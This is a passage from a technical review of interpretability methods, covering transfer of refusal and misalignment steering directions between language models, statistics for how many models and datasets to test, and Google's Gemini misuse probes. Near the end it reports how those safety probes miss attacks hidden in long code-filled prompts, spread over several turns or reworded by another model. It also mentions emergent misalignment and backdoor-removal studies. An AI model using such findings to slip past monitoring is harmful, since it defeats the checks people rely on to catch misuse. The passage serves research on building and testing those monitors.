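| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and relevant prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School mathematics questions only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Control: a random direction carried by the first map | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

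The 5,400 ordinary questions covered nine domains. The prompts for refusal were 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions. Negative values mean that the tool chose worse answers than the target does when it picks its most probable answer. The targets' own review probes averaged 89.5%.

The 102% recovery has a 95% interval of 99 to 106%, so it doesn't show that carried directions are better than the targets' own. It also applies to only one steering strength per target, and recovery over the whole range of strengths was 95%.

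Model size and family made little difference to how well the refusal direction transferred once the map included relevant prompts. Recovery averaged 102% both within and across families. Transferring the direction from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion gave 101% recovery, and the reverse gave 96%. As few as 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were usually enough. With sets this small, 97% of 500 runs recovered at least 80% of the effect, although the worst recovered only 44%.

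Carrying the refusal direction between models saves no labelling, because 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts are enough to build a direction in the target model itself, and this recovered 97%. Carrying was more useful for the detectors. On ARC, the carried direction was worth about 25 labelled questions in the target model.

### Control directions

Any large enough change to a model's activations can disrupt its behaviour, so an effect alone doesn't show that the direction matters. Armstrong and colleagues therefore tried three controls of the same strength: a random direction, a random direction at right angles to the target's own refusal direction, and a random direction from the source that had passed through the map. The last one tests whether the map turns any direction into something like a refusal direction. None recovered more than 1% of the effect on harmless prompts.

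The third control used only the map fitted on ordinary questions, but the 102% recovery came from a map fitted partly on harmful and harmless instructions. That map might push unrelated directions slightly towards refusal. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, but running the control through the same map would have shown whether it contributes.

### Coverage

A map can carry only what varied in the prompts used to fit it. Armstrong and colleagues measure this with a coverage score. Let $\delta$ be the tool in the source model, and let $X$ hold the source's activations on the map's prompts, with their average subtracted. The setting $\lambda$ discourages large weights in the map. Coverage is

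$$c=\frac{\lVert\delta\,(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top X\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert}$$

Suppose activations have two entries and the tool is $\delta=(3,4)$, which has length 5. On the map's prompts, the squared variation in the first entry adds up to 99, and the second entry never changes. With $\lambda=1$, the formula keeps 99/(99 + 1) = 0.99 of the tool's first entry and 0/(0 + 1) = 0 of its second. That leaves (2.97, 0), so coverage is 2.97/5, or about 0.59.

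If both models had identical activations, the target's own direction would be (3, 4), while the carried one would point along (1, 0), about 53 degrees away. If we then add prompts that make the second entry vary as much as the first, and independently of it, the formula gives (2.97, 3.96), coverage rises to 0.99, and the carried direction matches the target's own.

Armstrong and colleagues also proved a limit on the error. If the two models' activations correspond linearly on all the relevant prompts, the angle $\theta$ between the expected carried direction and the target's expected own direction satisfies

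$$\sin\theta\le\kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

where $\kappa$ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models and the tool. For refusal, coverage averaged 0.88 with ordinary questions and 0.995 with relevant prompts. In the best case, $\kappa=1$, these values allow errors of up to 28 and 6 degrees. A larger $\kappa$ makes the guarantee weaker.

In the refusal experiments, runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, and runs with coverage below 0.8 recovered 4%. But coverage did not predict which pairs of models would do well with the map from ordinary questions. Coverage is a check on the prompts, so a developer would still need to test the particular pair of models.

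The ARC results show that covering a topic is not enough for good recovery. Recovery was only 16%, even though the ordinary questions included 600 from ARC. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer, but the map's prompts contained only questions and so lacked that format.

Coverage also helps explain an earlier negative result. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) fitted maps on questions from one reasoning domain and found that they failed on another in all 20 pairings of models tested. In the later study, a map fitted on all nine domains worked about as well in each as a specialised map, but a map fitted on only eight predicted activations in the ninth worse than guessing their average.

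### 110 pairs from 11 models

With the map from ordinary questions, refusal recovery averaged 54%. Armstrong and colleagues give two 95% intervals for this average, both from bootstrapping, which recalculates the average on many random samples drawn from the original results. Resampling pairs gave an interval of 47 to 59%, and resampling models gave 37 to 70%.

Resampling pairs treats the results as independent, but each model appears in many pairs. Average recovery was 12% when the target was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 81% for the smallest Gemma, so one difficult target lowers ten results. Resampling models includes or leaves out all of a model's pairs together, which shows how much the average depends on which models the researchers chose. The intervals from resampling models were generally two to three times wider than those from resampling pairs, and they are the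 right ones for a claim about other models.

### When random directions work too

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) got a much less encouraging result. It fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code, after which they often put code into answers to unrelated questions. Subtracting a model's own misalignment direction reduced the number of such answers by 21 to 51 out of 115. Directions taken from other models reduced it by 13 to 46 in six of the 12 ordered pairs of models.

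In all six pairs, however, a random direction of the same size achieved at least half the reduction, which was the study's threshold for failing a control. A carried direction may therefore still have done somewhat better than a random one, but a developer could not tell how much of the improvement came from targeting misalignment and how much from disturbing the model.

The size of the change may explain the problem. In the Qwen model, random directions matched in size to its own misalignment direction changed the count by at most two, while a random direction matched in size to the one from Gemma produced at least half of a 43-answer reduction. Random directions contain nothing from either source, so the second probably had more effect only because it was larger. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by giving carried directions the same strength as the target model's own.

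Poor coverage is another possible cause. Syed used the same 115 prompts for all these steps, and 115 prompts can cover only a small part of a space with more than a thousand dimensions. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a better map.

Oozeer and colleagues (2025) had reported more success in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Oozeer's team transferred steering vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger phrase sets off) between models with up to 3 billion parameters, using maps trained on data from the task itself. The coverage account would predict this success, but the study doesn't show whether a map trained on other data would have worked.

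Recovery can be misleading when the target's own direction has little effect. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Agarwal (2026) carried steering directions between five models and reported success rates of 65.7% at baseline, 68.0% with the targets' own directions, and 71.0% with carried directions. Recovery would be 5.3/2.3, or 230%, but it is that high only because the targets' own directions added so little. The difference between carried and own directions was not statistically significant.

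Results can also differ within one model family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took vectors that change a model's output language and carried them between two Gemma 2 models. For the Bulgarian–English pair, steering the smaller model worked 31% of the time with its own vector and 1% with the carried one. Vectors for languages that are common in web text transferred better.

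Some types of tool also carry over better than others. *VERS* (2026) took a direction that shortens written reasoning in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and mapped it into larger ones. It worked at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters. A second tool, which describes activations in words and then reconstructs them, carried over only partly. Its reconstructions preserved 33 to 39% of the variation in the two larger models tested, compared with 63% in the original.

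### A carried tool keeps its faults

Recovery compares a tool carried over from another model with one made by the same recipe in the target model. If the recipe is flawed, both tools can share the flaw, and recovery will still be high.

With the Phi model, adding relevant prompts to the map made the results worse in a test of whether suppressing a refusal direction carried over from another model reduced refusals. Recovery fell from 21–69%, depending on the source, to 4–13%. Armstrong and colleagues traced this to a step that rescales all activations to the same length. In Phi, a direction built from rescaled activations works poorly even without transfer, and the better map reproduced that faulty direction more accurately.

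A shortcut in a probe carries over in the same way. The earlier falsehood probe had direction (1, 3), where the first entry stood for falsehood and the second for the word "not". If another model, B, stores the same information in the opposite order and at twice the size, a perfect map turns the probe into (6, 2).

| Statement | False? | Activation in model B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon is in France | No | (0, 0) | 0 |
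| Lyon is not in France | Yes | (6, 2) | 40 |
| Lyon is in Japan | Yes | (0, 2) | 4 |
| Lyon is not in Japan | No | (6, 0) | 36 |

Training a probe in model B on the first two statements would also give (6, 2), so recovery is 100% even though both probes rank the last two statements backwards. Repeating the transfer in 110 pairs of models with the same two properties would produce 110 successes, each with the same error.

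The correctness direction could have a less obvious version of this fault. Armstrong and colleagues built and tested it on different questions from the same dataset, TruthfulQA. The true answer to some of these questions is the longest one, so a direction that partly detects length could raise accuracy in every model. The experiments don't show that this happened, but successful transfer doesn't rule it out.

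Successful transfer shows that two models have corresponding representations of whatever the tool detects, at least on the kinds of prompts the map covers. This is better evidence of shared structure than the same recipe working separately in each model. But the evidence applies only to the use researchers tested. The team never steered with the correctness or sentiment tools, and Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for detecting a property is not the best one for steering it.

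The uncertainty about what the refusal direction represents also carries over to other models. If it represents harm in one model, it may represent harm in the others and still make them all refuse. To find out, researchers need prompts that separate harm from refusal, such as harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it declines.

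## How many models, datasets and prompts are enough

Running a thousand test questions from one dataset on one model measures that combination precisely, but it samples only one model and one dataset, so it can't show how much the result would change with others. Researchers can use standard statistical formulas to calculate how much each extra model, dataset or question would reduce the uncertainty, and how many successes they need to rule out a given failure rate.

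### Four sources of error

Suppose researchers want to know how far a steering method shifts a behaviour on average, across all the models and datasets on which people might use it. They try it on $M$ models and $D$ datasets, with $N$ items (single prompts) for each combination of the two. The effect on item $i$ of dataset $d$ in model $m$, in percentage points, is

$$y_{mdi} = \mu + a_m + b_d + c_{md} + e_{mdi}$$

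Here $\mu$ is the average effect they are looking for. $a_m$ is how much stronger or weaker the method is in this model than in an average one, and $b_d$ is the same for the dataset. The interaction $c_{md}$ covers effects specific to the combination of model and dataset, such as when a dataset is hard to steer only in this model. $e_{mdi}$ is how far a single item is from the average for its model and dataset.

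If the researchers draw models, datasets and items independently and at random, averaging over $M$ models divides the variance between models by $M$. The other terms shrink in the same way, each according to how many separate draws it contains. Variances of independent terms add up, so the measured average has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_D^2}{D}+\frac{\sigma_{MD}^2}{MD}+\frac{\sigma_I^2}{MDN}$$

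Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and $\mu$.

Suppose the standard deviations are 10 points each for models, datasets and their interactions, and 50 points for items. With one model and 1,000 items from one dataset, the variance is 100 + 100 + 100 + 2.5 = 302.5 and the standard error is 17.4 points. Spreading the 1,000 runs over five models and five datasets, with 40 items in each combination, reduces the variance to 20 + 20 + 4 + 2.5 = 46.5 and the standard error to 6.8 points.

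| Models | Datasets | Items per combination | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 17.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 17.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 11.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | 1,000 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 4.8 |

Testing a hundred times as many items in one combination improves the result by a tenth of a point. Testing ten models on one dataset can't bring the error below 10 points, because the dataset's deviation affects every measurement.

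The four standard deviations are invented, and the best design depends on the real ones. Tan and colleagues found that mostly the same behaviours were easy to steer in different chat models, so a new dataset would be more useful there than a new model. Results for function vectors differed greatly between models, which would make a second model family more useful than another dataset.

The formula also assumes new items for every combination. Researchers usually run the same items on every model, so the effect of an item that is hard for all of them doesn't average out over models. If all the item variance in the five-by-five design came from such shared difficulty, the formula's last term would be 2,500/200 = 12.5, and the standard error would rise from 6.8 to 7.5.

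Prompt format is another source of error. If formats also have a standard deviation of 10 points, using one format throughout adds 100 to the variance and raises the standard error of the five-by-five design to 12.1. Testing five formats with every pairing of model and dataset would take 125 combinations instead of 25. Researchers can keep to 25 by rotating the formats so that each one appears once with every model and once with every dataset. This lowers the standard error to about 8.2, ignoring any interactions that involve the format. However, researchers then can't tell whether a poor result came from the format or from that particular pairing of model and dataset.

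### Test materials as a sample

Leaving out the first three terms makes chance results look like real effects. Suppose the true average effect is zero, and a team tests 1,000 items in one combination and calculates the standard error from the items alone. The team gets a standard error of 1.6 points, so it will report an effect whenever the measured average is more than 3.1 points from zero. Because the real standard error is 17.4 points, this will happen about 86% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

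The psychologist Herbert Clark described this problem in 1973. He criticised language researchers for treating the participants in their experiments as a sample from a larger population, but not the words. They drew conclusions about language in general, although their statistics supported those conclusions only for the words they had used. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, the false positive rate was at least ten times the intended rate.

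*The generalizability crisis* (Yarkoni, 2020) argues that, despite Clark's criticism, psychologists still rarely allow for variation between stimuli, tasks or research sites as they do for variation between people, even when they clearly mean their conclusions to cover other stimuli, tasks or sites. In interpretability research, models correspond to participants and datasets to stimuli. Interpretability studies often have even less basis for generalising than the experiments Clark criticised, because they test a single model, while those experiments had many participants.

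*Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* gives methods from psychology for calculating how likely a study is to detect an effect when a sample of participants responds to a sample of stimuli. A team with rough estimates of the four variances could use the same approach to choose how many models and datasets to test.

Those estimates require more than one model, because a single model gives no information about how much models differ. With two or three, the estimate is so rough that the interval around the average has to be much wider. For results that follow a bell curve, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way when the sample is large. When researchers estimate the spread from only two models, that multiplier is 12.7. It falls to 4.3 for three models, 2.8 for five and 2.3 for ten. With a multiplier of 2.8, the average effect in the five-by-five design would have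 to be about 19 points before the team could distinguish it from zero.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) gives a similar warning about the number of questions. It advises against relying on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the usual multiplier of 1.96 for large samples, when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. One of its examples is a benchmark with 20 questions. If a study tests four models on 10,000 questions, the small number of models still limits any claim about models.

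### Successes without a failure

Often the question is simply whether a method works in a model at all. Suppose it fails in a share $p$ of models. The chance that it works in $k$ independently chosen models is $(1-p)^k$. If this chance is below 5%, a run of $k$ successes would be surprising, which is a reason to reject that value of $p$. The largest failure rate that the successes don't rule out satisfies $(1-p)^k=0.05$, so

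$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/k}$$

| Successes, no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 36 | 8% |
| 59 | 5% |

Three successes without a failure are therefore compatible with a method that fails in most models. It takes at least five to support the claim that the method works in more than half of them, and even after ten, it could still fail in a quarter. If one of the ten tests fails, the possible failure rate rises to 39%.

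The bound depends on what counts as success, so researchers have to set a threshold in advance. For example, a method that recovers 60% of a model's performance could pass or fail depending on the threshold. Researchers must also report every model they tried, because the bound is meaningless if they leave out the failures.

### Related models

Models from one family tend to succeed or fail together. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the results of two models in the same family, and suppose that different families are independent. If a team tests $k$ models, with $m$ from each family, the variance of their average is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times what it would be for unrelated models. The test is then about as informative as one with this many unrelated models:

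$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The table uses a correlation of 0.5. Its last column puts the effective number into the zero-failure formula, which is an approximation.

| Ten models | Effective number | Possible failure rate after ten successes |
|---|---|---|
| One from each of ten families | 10 | 26% |
| Two from each of five families | 6.7 | 36% |
| Five from each of two families | 3.3 | 59% |
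| All from one family | 1.8 | 81% |

The effective number of models from a single family cannot exceed $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred Llama models would provide less evidence than two unrelated models.

The original test of the refusal direction was unusually broad, covering 13 models from five families. The direction worked in all 13, which would put the failure rate below 21% if the models were independent. But if the models in each family always succeed or fail together, the test amounts to five successes, and the bound is 45%. The right figure is probably somewhere between the two, and nobody appears to have measured $\rho$ for methods of this kind. Families from different developers may also be correlated, since they all use transformers and learn from overlapping web text.

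The same reasoning applies to datasets. Two sets of true and false statements that share a shortcut provide little more evidence than one, even if their topics are very different.

A more basic problem is that all these calculations assume a random sample, which no one has drawn. Researchers test the models they can download, which leaves out most of the strongest commercial models and all future ones. Trott points out that cognitive science has a similar weakness, having long relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries.

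The objection is sound, so the standard error and the zero-failure bound are only lower limits on the real uncertainty. If small open models are easier to steer than large closed ones, testing more small open models will narrow the error bars around the wrong value. The two measures are still useful for rejecting weak evidence, because if three successes would be too few even in a random sample, they are certainly too few in a convenience sample.

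Researchers can partly make up for the lack of a random sample by choosing models that differ in ways likely to matter. Trott lists size, depth, the amount and variety of training data, and initial parameters. A large model from a different developer tests a method more severely than another size of a familiar model. If the method fails on that model, the team learns something about where it stops working.

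### Proposed standards

In *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), who counted testing practices in genomics, want interpretability research to follow clinical trials, which have a fixed design and must report harmful effects. They sort their guidelines by effort. With little effort, researchers can apply at least three methods of different types, compare them with random importance scores, choose their measures before looking at the explanations, and report the distribution of results over all test samples. With more computing, they can also check whether the highlighted parts of an input affect the prediction, and test different kinds of sequence. Laboratory experiments take the most effort, and researchers should select the targets by stratified random sampling and register them in advance.

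Most of this carries over to language models, and the easy measures are the most valuable. Reporting the whole distribution of results in early steering experiments would have revealed the inputs on which steering had the opposite of its intended effect, with almost no extra work. But a study can follow the guidelines and still test only one model. The minimum of three methods is also a judgement, not the result of a calculation. Three methods that agree may share a fault, and if they disagree, one of them may still be right.

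A researcher can run the same prompt with and without a steering vector, which makes each comparison much more precise. Clinical trials need random assignment because doctors, unlike researchers testing a model, can't give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that when two models answer the same questions, researchers analyse the difference on each question instead of the two averages. This pairing works equally well for two methods on the same test cases. If their results have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

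Miller's other main proposal concerns questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. Answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together, so the usual standard error is too small. Let $r_{i,c}$ be the score on question $i$ of group $c$ minus the average score over all questions, and let $n$ be the number of questions. The corrected error is

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{SE^2+\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_{j>i}r_{i,c}\,r_{j,c}}$$

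Suppose a model answers two questions on each of two passages, and gets both right for one passage and both wrong for the other. The usual standard error is 0.29, but corrected for the grouping of questions by passage it is 0.38. The difference can be much larger in practice. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions in 588 groups, Miller found a corrected standard error of 1.34, compared with 0.44 from the usual formula. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the correction nearly doubled the standard error.

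A study could treat each model family as a group, as Armstrong and colleagues did with each model when they resampled their results. But the correction needs a reasonable number of groups. With only one, the terms under the square root almost cancel, and the formula gives an error close to zero however much groups differ. A team that tested one model and applied the correction by model would therefore get a very small, meaningless error bar.

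Holding out a model family can reveal whether researchers tuned a method to the cases they report, which error bars can't. The team chooses the layer, strength and other settings on some families, fixes the procedure for setting them, and then runs it once on a family not used in development. Each held-out family counts as one trial in the zero-failure formula. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, used a similar design for a tool that predicts which probes will stop working after an update. On kinds of update it had not learned from, the tool still ranked the damage better than simple averages did.

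### Controls with untrained networks

A method can also appear to succeed because the test is too easy to pass. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it tested many locations without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes similar results in language models, where probes and other tools find apparently meaningful patterns in networks that have learned nothing.

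They propose repeating each analysis on copies of the network with random parameters. If $T$ is the score on the trained network and $T_b$ is the score on random copy $b$ out of $B$, then

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}$$

A small $\hat p$ means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. Méloux and colleagues applied this test to BERT, using 20 random copies. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, also beat guessing, but only those in the middle layers beat the random copies.

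This doesn't show that BERT has no information about sentiment. Random networks preserve much of the information about which words a text contains, and words such as "awful" are enough to classify many reviews. The test compares the trained network with that baseline, and 20 random copies give it little power. The smallest possible $\hat p$ is 1/21, or 0.048, so a result fails at the usual 5% level if even one random copy does as well as the trained network. A team that tests all 12 layers of BERT with a Bonferroni correction would need at least 239 copies for any layer to pass. That is practical for BERT but much less so for a model with 70 billion parameters.

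Méloux and colleagues call this control a very low bar. For example, the lie probe that learned the word "not" would easily beat probes on random networks if training had made negation more prominent in the activations, but it would still rank new statements backwards. For steering, the matching control is a random direction of the same strength, which exposed the problem in Syed's transfer experiment. Even the smallest study should include these controls because they help establish that a result is real in one test case, but they can't replace additional test cases.

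### Google's probes for Gemini

Someone who relies on a tool in one product has a different problem. The model is fixed, so the spread between models no longer matters, but the users will send many kinds of text. For a fixed model, the variance of the average over datasets is

$$\frac{\sigma_D^2+\sigma_{MD}^2}{D}+\frac{\sigma_I^2}{DN}$$

With the same invented values as before, 1,000 items from one dataset give a standard error of 14.2 points, while 40 items from each of 25 datasets give 3.2 points. Testing other models would barely reduce this error.

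In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) test probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect users who want help with cyberattacks. The findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in public versions of Gemini. The main experiments cover only this model and this kind of misuse, but the team varied the inputs. It measured nine error rates, four for harmless prompts that a probe flags and five for attacks that it misses. Every test set differed in some way from the training data. For example, the ordinary prompts for training and testing came from different Google products.

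The most damaging change was in prompt length. The team trained most of its probes only on short prompts, then hid attacks in very long prompts filled with code.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
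| MultiMax with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The linear probe fails because it averages its score over all tokens. Suppose each token of an attack scores 5, each token of ordinary code scores −1, and the probe flags any average above 0. A 1,000-token attack on its own averages 5, so the probe flags it. If the same attack follows 899,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average is about −0.99, and the probe does not flag it. MultiMax avoids this by using only the highest-scoring token for each of several learned patterns, but in a long text some harmless token is likely to score highly. The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest.

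Tests on short prompts alone would have shown almost no difference between these probes. A team that added only long attacks would have preferred MultiMax, which caught all of them but would also have flagged four out of five ordinary long prompts. Finding a usable probe required testing on both long attacks and ordinary long prompts.

The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation and 42% of those that another model had reworded. No probe or language model was best on every test set. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that many of their results have wide error bars, and they could not establish which of their three leading designs was best.

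In one study, researchers trained each probe from 100 seeds and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. This reduced the overall test error only slightly, whereas a better design more than halved it. For a probe in a fixed model, extra seeds are therefore a poor substitute for extra kinds of input, but they do show how much of a difference between two designs could be due to luck.

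Training on broader data also solved the problem of length, as the third row of the table shows, but it was 22 times as expensive. Testing on long prompts was much cheaper than training on them because the team had to process only the test set. A developer without the budget to train on every kind of input can therefore still test where the tool fails.

### Retesting after an update

Developers soon fine-tune or compress a deployed model, or replace it with a new release, and each change produces activations that a probe trained on the original model has never seen. Duan trained probes for four purposes on two chat models, then tested the unchanged probes after 12 kinds of model update. Rounding the parameters to save memory lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in about 2% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54%.

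The damage depended on the probe's purpose. Drops of this size affected 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information and 8% for probes that separate safe requests from similar unsafe ones. Most of the information was still in the activations, but in a slightly different direction. In a follow-up test, Duan fitted a map between the old and new activations without using labels, which repaired all 111 damaged cases that needed it. This result is encouraging, but it comes from two small models.

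A probe's AUROC can barely change even when its behavior changes enough for users to notice at once. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probe or threshold. In the worst case, the probe then flagged 15.1% of them. Across the study's 18 cases, the share of flagged prompts at least doubled in ten and fell by half or more in one. AUROC changed by at most 0.006 in every case where the threshold failed, and all 18 cases would have passed Duan's criteria.

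In the nine cases of the study's first phase, running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold from the scores returned the false-alarm rate to its target. This required no new labels. A new threshold can't repair a probe that no longer ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, so a developer also needs to rerun the labelled harmful prompts.

About a thousand harmless prompts are enough to check the false-alarm rate. If the rate is 1%, they would produce about ten false alarms, and a count of exactly ten would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.8%. At the worst rate in the study, they would produce about 150.

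### Minimums for three uses

The calculations give the number of test cases needed for a chosen level of risk. Researchers still have to choose that level and judge which models count as unrelated and which datasets are different enough. The table separates these judgments from the calculations.

| Use | Suggested minimum | Derived | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | One model, two datasets that break the likeliest shortcut, and a random control | One success leaves a possible failure rate of 95% in other models | Two datasets; the choice of shortcut and control |
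| Claim about a method in general | Five unrelated model families, five datasets and several prompt formats | Five successes put the failure rate below 45% | That "more than half of models" is a strong enough claim; that the families are unrelated |
| Reliance on a tool in one deployed model | That model, with every known kind of input, and a new test after each update | About 1,000 harmless and 400 harmful prompts of each kind | The precision required; the list of kinds |

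For a first demonstration of a method, testing on a second dataset is more useful than testing on a second model, because a shortcut in the data can make the method appear to work on every model when it doesn't. The paper should name the model in its claim.

Stronger general claims need more evidence. To support a failure rate below 10%, a team would need 29 successes in unrelated models without a failure, and there may not be 29 unrelated families to test. Counting successes therefore cannot currently establish that a method works in nearly all language models. That would require a tested explanation of why the method works, which researchers could use to predict the exceptions.

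The recommendation of 400 harmful prompts is based on how precisely they measure a probe's miss rate. If the probe misses about 10% of attacks, the standard error on 400 prompts is 1.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about three points either way. Fewer prompts are enough for a first check of a probe that should miss almost none. Catching 59 out of 59 shows with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, although showing that it is below 1% would take 299 out of 299. These sample sizes apply separately to each kind of input. A low miss rate on them doesn't mean the probe will stop an attacker who keeps trying until something works.

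Cost is a weaker objection to these minimums than it seems. The five-by-five design takes the same 1,000 runs as a large test on one model. The extra expense lies in preparing each model and dataset, and the variance formula can help divide the budget. If preparing a model costs $C_M$ and preparing a dataset costs $C_D$, and interactions are small, the error is lowest when

$$\frac{M}{D}=\frac{\sigma_M}{\sigma_D}\sqrt{\frac{C_D}{C_M}}$$

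If results vary as much across models as across datasets, but a model costs four times as much to prepare as a dataset, a team should use twice as many datasets as models. Four models and eight datasets cost the same as five models and four datasets, but give a smaller error.

Testing in stages saves more work. If a method works in only 30% of models, it will pass on two unrelated ones 9% of the time, so most bad general claims would fail within two tests. A team can start with the model and dataset where it most expects trouble, and run the full set only if the method passes. An early failure then takes little work to find, but the team must still report it.

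For a deployed tool, collecting and labelling prompts of every kind takes the most effort, but the developer does it only once. Rerunning a few thousand stored prompts after an update takes little computing compared with the update itself. The list of kinds goes out of date as users find new ways to use a model, so the developer has to add prompts for those uses to the next test.
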